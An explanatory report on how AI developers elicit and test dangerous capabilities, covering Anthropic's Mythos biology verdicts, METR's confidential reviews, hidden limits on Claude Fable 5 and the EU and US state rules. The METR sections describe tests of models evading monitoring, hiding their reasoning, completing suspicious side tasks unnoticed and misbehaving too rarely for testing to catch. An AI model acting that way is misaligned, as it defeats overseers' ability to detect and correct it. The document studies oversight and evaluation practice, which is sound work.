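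The experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version than in the finished model, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. The experts may therefore have rated a model slightly weaker at science than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but said the problem with the earlier version modestly reduced its confidence and that it was working on a remedy.

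Outside researchers who assessed the public evidence that month agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they objected that the verdict relied too heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that the RNA test had under-elicited the model. A million tokens cost about $50, while they put a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores changed with more computing power, or explain why the existing limit was adequate.

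The gains in Anthropic's own longer version of the test partly support the suspicion, though nobody can tell how much the extra tokens contributed. A higher score would probably not have changed the verdict, because the model had already passed Anthropic's first mark and Anthropic had decided that the test could not establish CB-2 by itself. Under-elicitation would be a more serious problem in the work with experts, where Anthropic was looking for the ideas and judgement it says the model lacks.

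Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.1 partly by comparing it with its predecessor, Mythos 5, and found modest gains but no significant improvement in the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold. Small gains add up, so a company that makes this comparison at every release should occasionally compare its latest model with one from a year earlier.

In November Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. It again put biology safeguards on the public version and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), offered the less restricted version to organisations that apply for access. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

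## What outside reviewers and regulators can check

The public can see only summaries of much of the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusions about its Mythos models, such as staff experience and internal measures of research speed. A reviewer with confidential access can see more. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times. It reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025, a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and the AI research section of the February risk report in May.

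### What METR saw

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the complete report, the version it planned to publish, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and a draft critique by its own stress-testing team. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the list but not Anthropic's answers, which METR could not publish.

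Several items on the list concern elicitation. One was that METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best seen inside Anthropic. Another was that the model had no known abilities that depended on tools, settings or elicitation methods Anthropic had kept from METR. A reviewer who got honest answers on both points would know whether a developer has a better set-up than the one it has disclosed.

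METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is reassuring, but one interview is a weak check on a large company.

Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers with only the public version could not have found this mistake.

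METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next, though Anthropic had explained part of its method and shared some supporting evidence. Anthropic also used effective compute to define the sixfold safety buffer it set in 2023, so an outside reviewer would have had trouble confirming that a model was still within the buffer.

### How METR judged the redactions

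METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed from its sabotage reports, whether the company's stated reasons for removing it were right, whether the company had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025 the redactions covered technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. METR found them justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the only ones that mattered to its assessment, which were the estimates of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The final report at least told readers that METR had received an estimate of effective compute.

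Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

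This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use redactions to hide bad news. It also means the redacted passages contained little extra support for Anthropic's case.

But companies also withhold information by leaving it out when they summarise a document, and readers can't see these omissions as they can see redactions. In the AI research section, Anthropic had no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it had not published. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

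### The terms of access

METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, and the companies could read its reviews before publication.

| Review | Company's power over publication | Change METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Review to protect confidential information | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Review and approval | One reference removed |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | Review and a general veto | One minor point reworded |
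| Anthropic's AI research verdict, 2026 | Review and a general veto | None |

METR accepted the veto because it and Anthropic were still piloting the process, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Even without edits, a veto could distort the public record, because readers would see only the reviews the company allowed. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk all three times, so the arrangement has not been tested by a major disagreement.

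The change to the Opus 4.6 review made METR's wording less specific about how Anthropic had scaled up and trained the model. The change to the gpt-oss review is more troubling because it concerned the missing criteria for OpenAI's High threshold. METR had asked OpenAI for those criteria, and in discussing OpenAI's response it compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so, disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore know that the draft differed from the paper in some way relevant to the thresholds, but they don't know what the difference was.

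METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar process. Replying to a reader on METR's behalf, Sato said METR had redacted details of another list of assumptions, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato thought the redactions were acceptable for a public document that was not meant as a tool for robust, formal oversight.

For a broader study in early 2026, METR negotiated more independence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies received a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But any of them could have withdrawn partway through, and they could redact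 or anonymise their own private information. METR marked only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

### What confidential access can settle

A reviewer with confidential access can confirm that an undisclosed test exists, read its result and compare it with the company's public summary. METR did this for the AI research verdict and found Anthropic's summaries generally consistent with what it had seen, apart from the misreported survey answer. A company that defends keeping its test details secret needs this kind of check, which doesn't require it to publish anything dangerous.

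Elicitation is harder to judge. In one test, Anthropic measured whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it. Anthropic called the model "clearly under-elicited" on this test and did not give a score. METR initially objected to the omission but dropped the objection after Anthropic privately confirmed that performance was low. That confirmation did not show how well the model would have done with better elicitation.

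Another test measured whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Anthropic described its result as an approximate upper bound, but METR expected that additional training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

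METR objected that Anthropic's evidence on the model's ability to hide its reasoning did not come from strong elicitation methods such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. METR could challenge this evidence because it had run its own preliminary tests, in which the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently even with its written reasoning turned off.

Transcripts can help a reviewer who cannot run new tests. METR's 2024 guidelines have evaluators improve their set-up on practice tasks before the real test. A reviewer can then read the test transcripts and check that every failed run has an explanation, and that the evaluators had tried to fix any similar failure they saw on the practice tasks. This can expose careless elicitation, but it can't show what a different scaffold or several weeks of fine-tuning would have achieved.

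Reviewers can also partly check a claim that testers had enough time. They could look at the schedule, the list of cancelled tests and the computing budget, and ask the staff what they would have done with another month. METR did not include such an audit in its reviews of Anthropic, and in the gpt-oss review it had to treat OpenAI's 14-day limit as a condition of the work. Even with complete records, a reviewer could not judge whether the time was adequate without some idea of what more testing would find, and that would require running tests.

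Confidential reviews can also arrive too late to affect a release. METR began its official review of the AI research section on 6 March and published the result on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

People without a confidential agreement can test only the public version of a model, and they need to know when a safeguard has interfered. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it openly passed flagged questions about biology and hacking to an older model. But for requests about building frontier language models, it weakened Fable's answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03%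 of traffic.

That share is tiny for ordinary users, but it could be very large in a test of AI research, where many of the tasks might be the kind Anthropic was limiting. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academic researchers would be unable to benchmark the model. If Fable scored low, testers would have had no way to tell whether it lacked an ability or Anthropic had suppressed it.

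Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the model can solve 60% of them, and a safeguard makes it fail 40 tasks of average difficulty, so that it solves only 36. If the safeguard is visible, the tester can set aside the 40 blocked tasks and calculate that the model solved 36 of the other 60, which gives the correct 60%, but if it is hidden, the tester will report 36%. Hidden limits therefore cause under-elicitation that even a skilled tester can't reliably correct. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* adds, more broadly, that outsiders would find it very hard to know if companies altered answers in this way without disclosing it.

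In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the limits so that it could release the model sooner. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden safeguard could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. After a day of criticism, the company called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make them visible. It revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests in its apps now went to an Opus model and users received a notice, while developers using its programming interface received a refusal with a reason.

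Testers could now tell a refusal from a failure, but they still could not measure how well the model would have answered the questions it refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how much the scores depended on how refusals were counted. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and hacking questions. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required that it keep users' prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

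None of this makes Anthropic's own scores too low, because Anthropic used the unrestricted version of Mythos to judge how dangerous the model is. But only testers whom Anthropic selects can check those scores.

### Europe's duty to elicit well

The European Union has the most specific rules on elicitation. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them were due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission released in July 2025. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, the code is voluntary, and developers may comply by other means. Meta declined to sign it.

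Signatories to the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation. The code's examples include tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and more computing power per question. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with this requirement, notes that the methods must match both what potential attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model.

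This leaves developers much less room to argue that better elicitation costs too much. OpenAI said in 2025 that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, but the code requires developers to keep up with the best methods even if nobody has standardised them. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), also calls for evaluation teams to have adequate time, staff and computing power. Deciding what counts as "state of the art" and "adequate" will be hard because companies keep their best techniques private.

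The code requires signatories to leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in their tests, including possible under-elicitation. A company can therefore answer critics by pointing to its conservative thresholds, but it can't simply assert that it has a buffer.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories send their model reports to the Commission's AI Office and can remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish, so the regulator can see evidence that the public cannot. The AI Office could therefore ask for the unpublished thresholds that OpenAI did not share with METR. It is unclear whether the office has enough specialists to judge elicitation.

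Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could lead developers to repeat an earlier mistake, because they judge similarity partly by benchmark scores, and weak elicitation might hide a difference between the models. The second could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

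Under the code, a signatory must elicit capabilities well even if its safeguards are strong, so the code gives little support to the reply that precaution makes the exact verdict less important. The approach in Anthropic's June system card is more relaxed. When safeguards keep the risk from a model low, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether the model has crossed a threshold.

### State laws and the White House deadline

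California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not set a standard for elicitation or a minimum testing time, and it does not require developers to hire an auditor. Developers can therefore choose their own thresholds, decide that fuller testing costs too much, or rely on precautionary safeguards, as long as they describe their approach and keep to it.

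SB 53 limits how far developers can use secrecy as a reply. A developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company would therefore take a legal risk by making up a reassuring private test, but probably not by honestly reporting a low score from a poor test.

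New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. That would have helped address developers' replies about both secrecy and cost, because an investigator could have rerun the tests with better elicitation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. Under that agreement, the act takes effect in January 2027, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Like SB 53, the act mainly limits what developers can conceal and lets them decide how thoroughly to test.

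The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The deadline implements an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

An auditor with full access could test a company's claims about private evidence and how much time its staff had. How much the commitment limits these two replies will depend on whether auditors can see unpublished results, run their own elicitation and publish a disagreement. An auditor who only checks internal controls might confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without assessing how good the procedure was. The minimum standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after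 the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.
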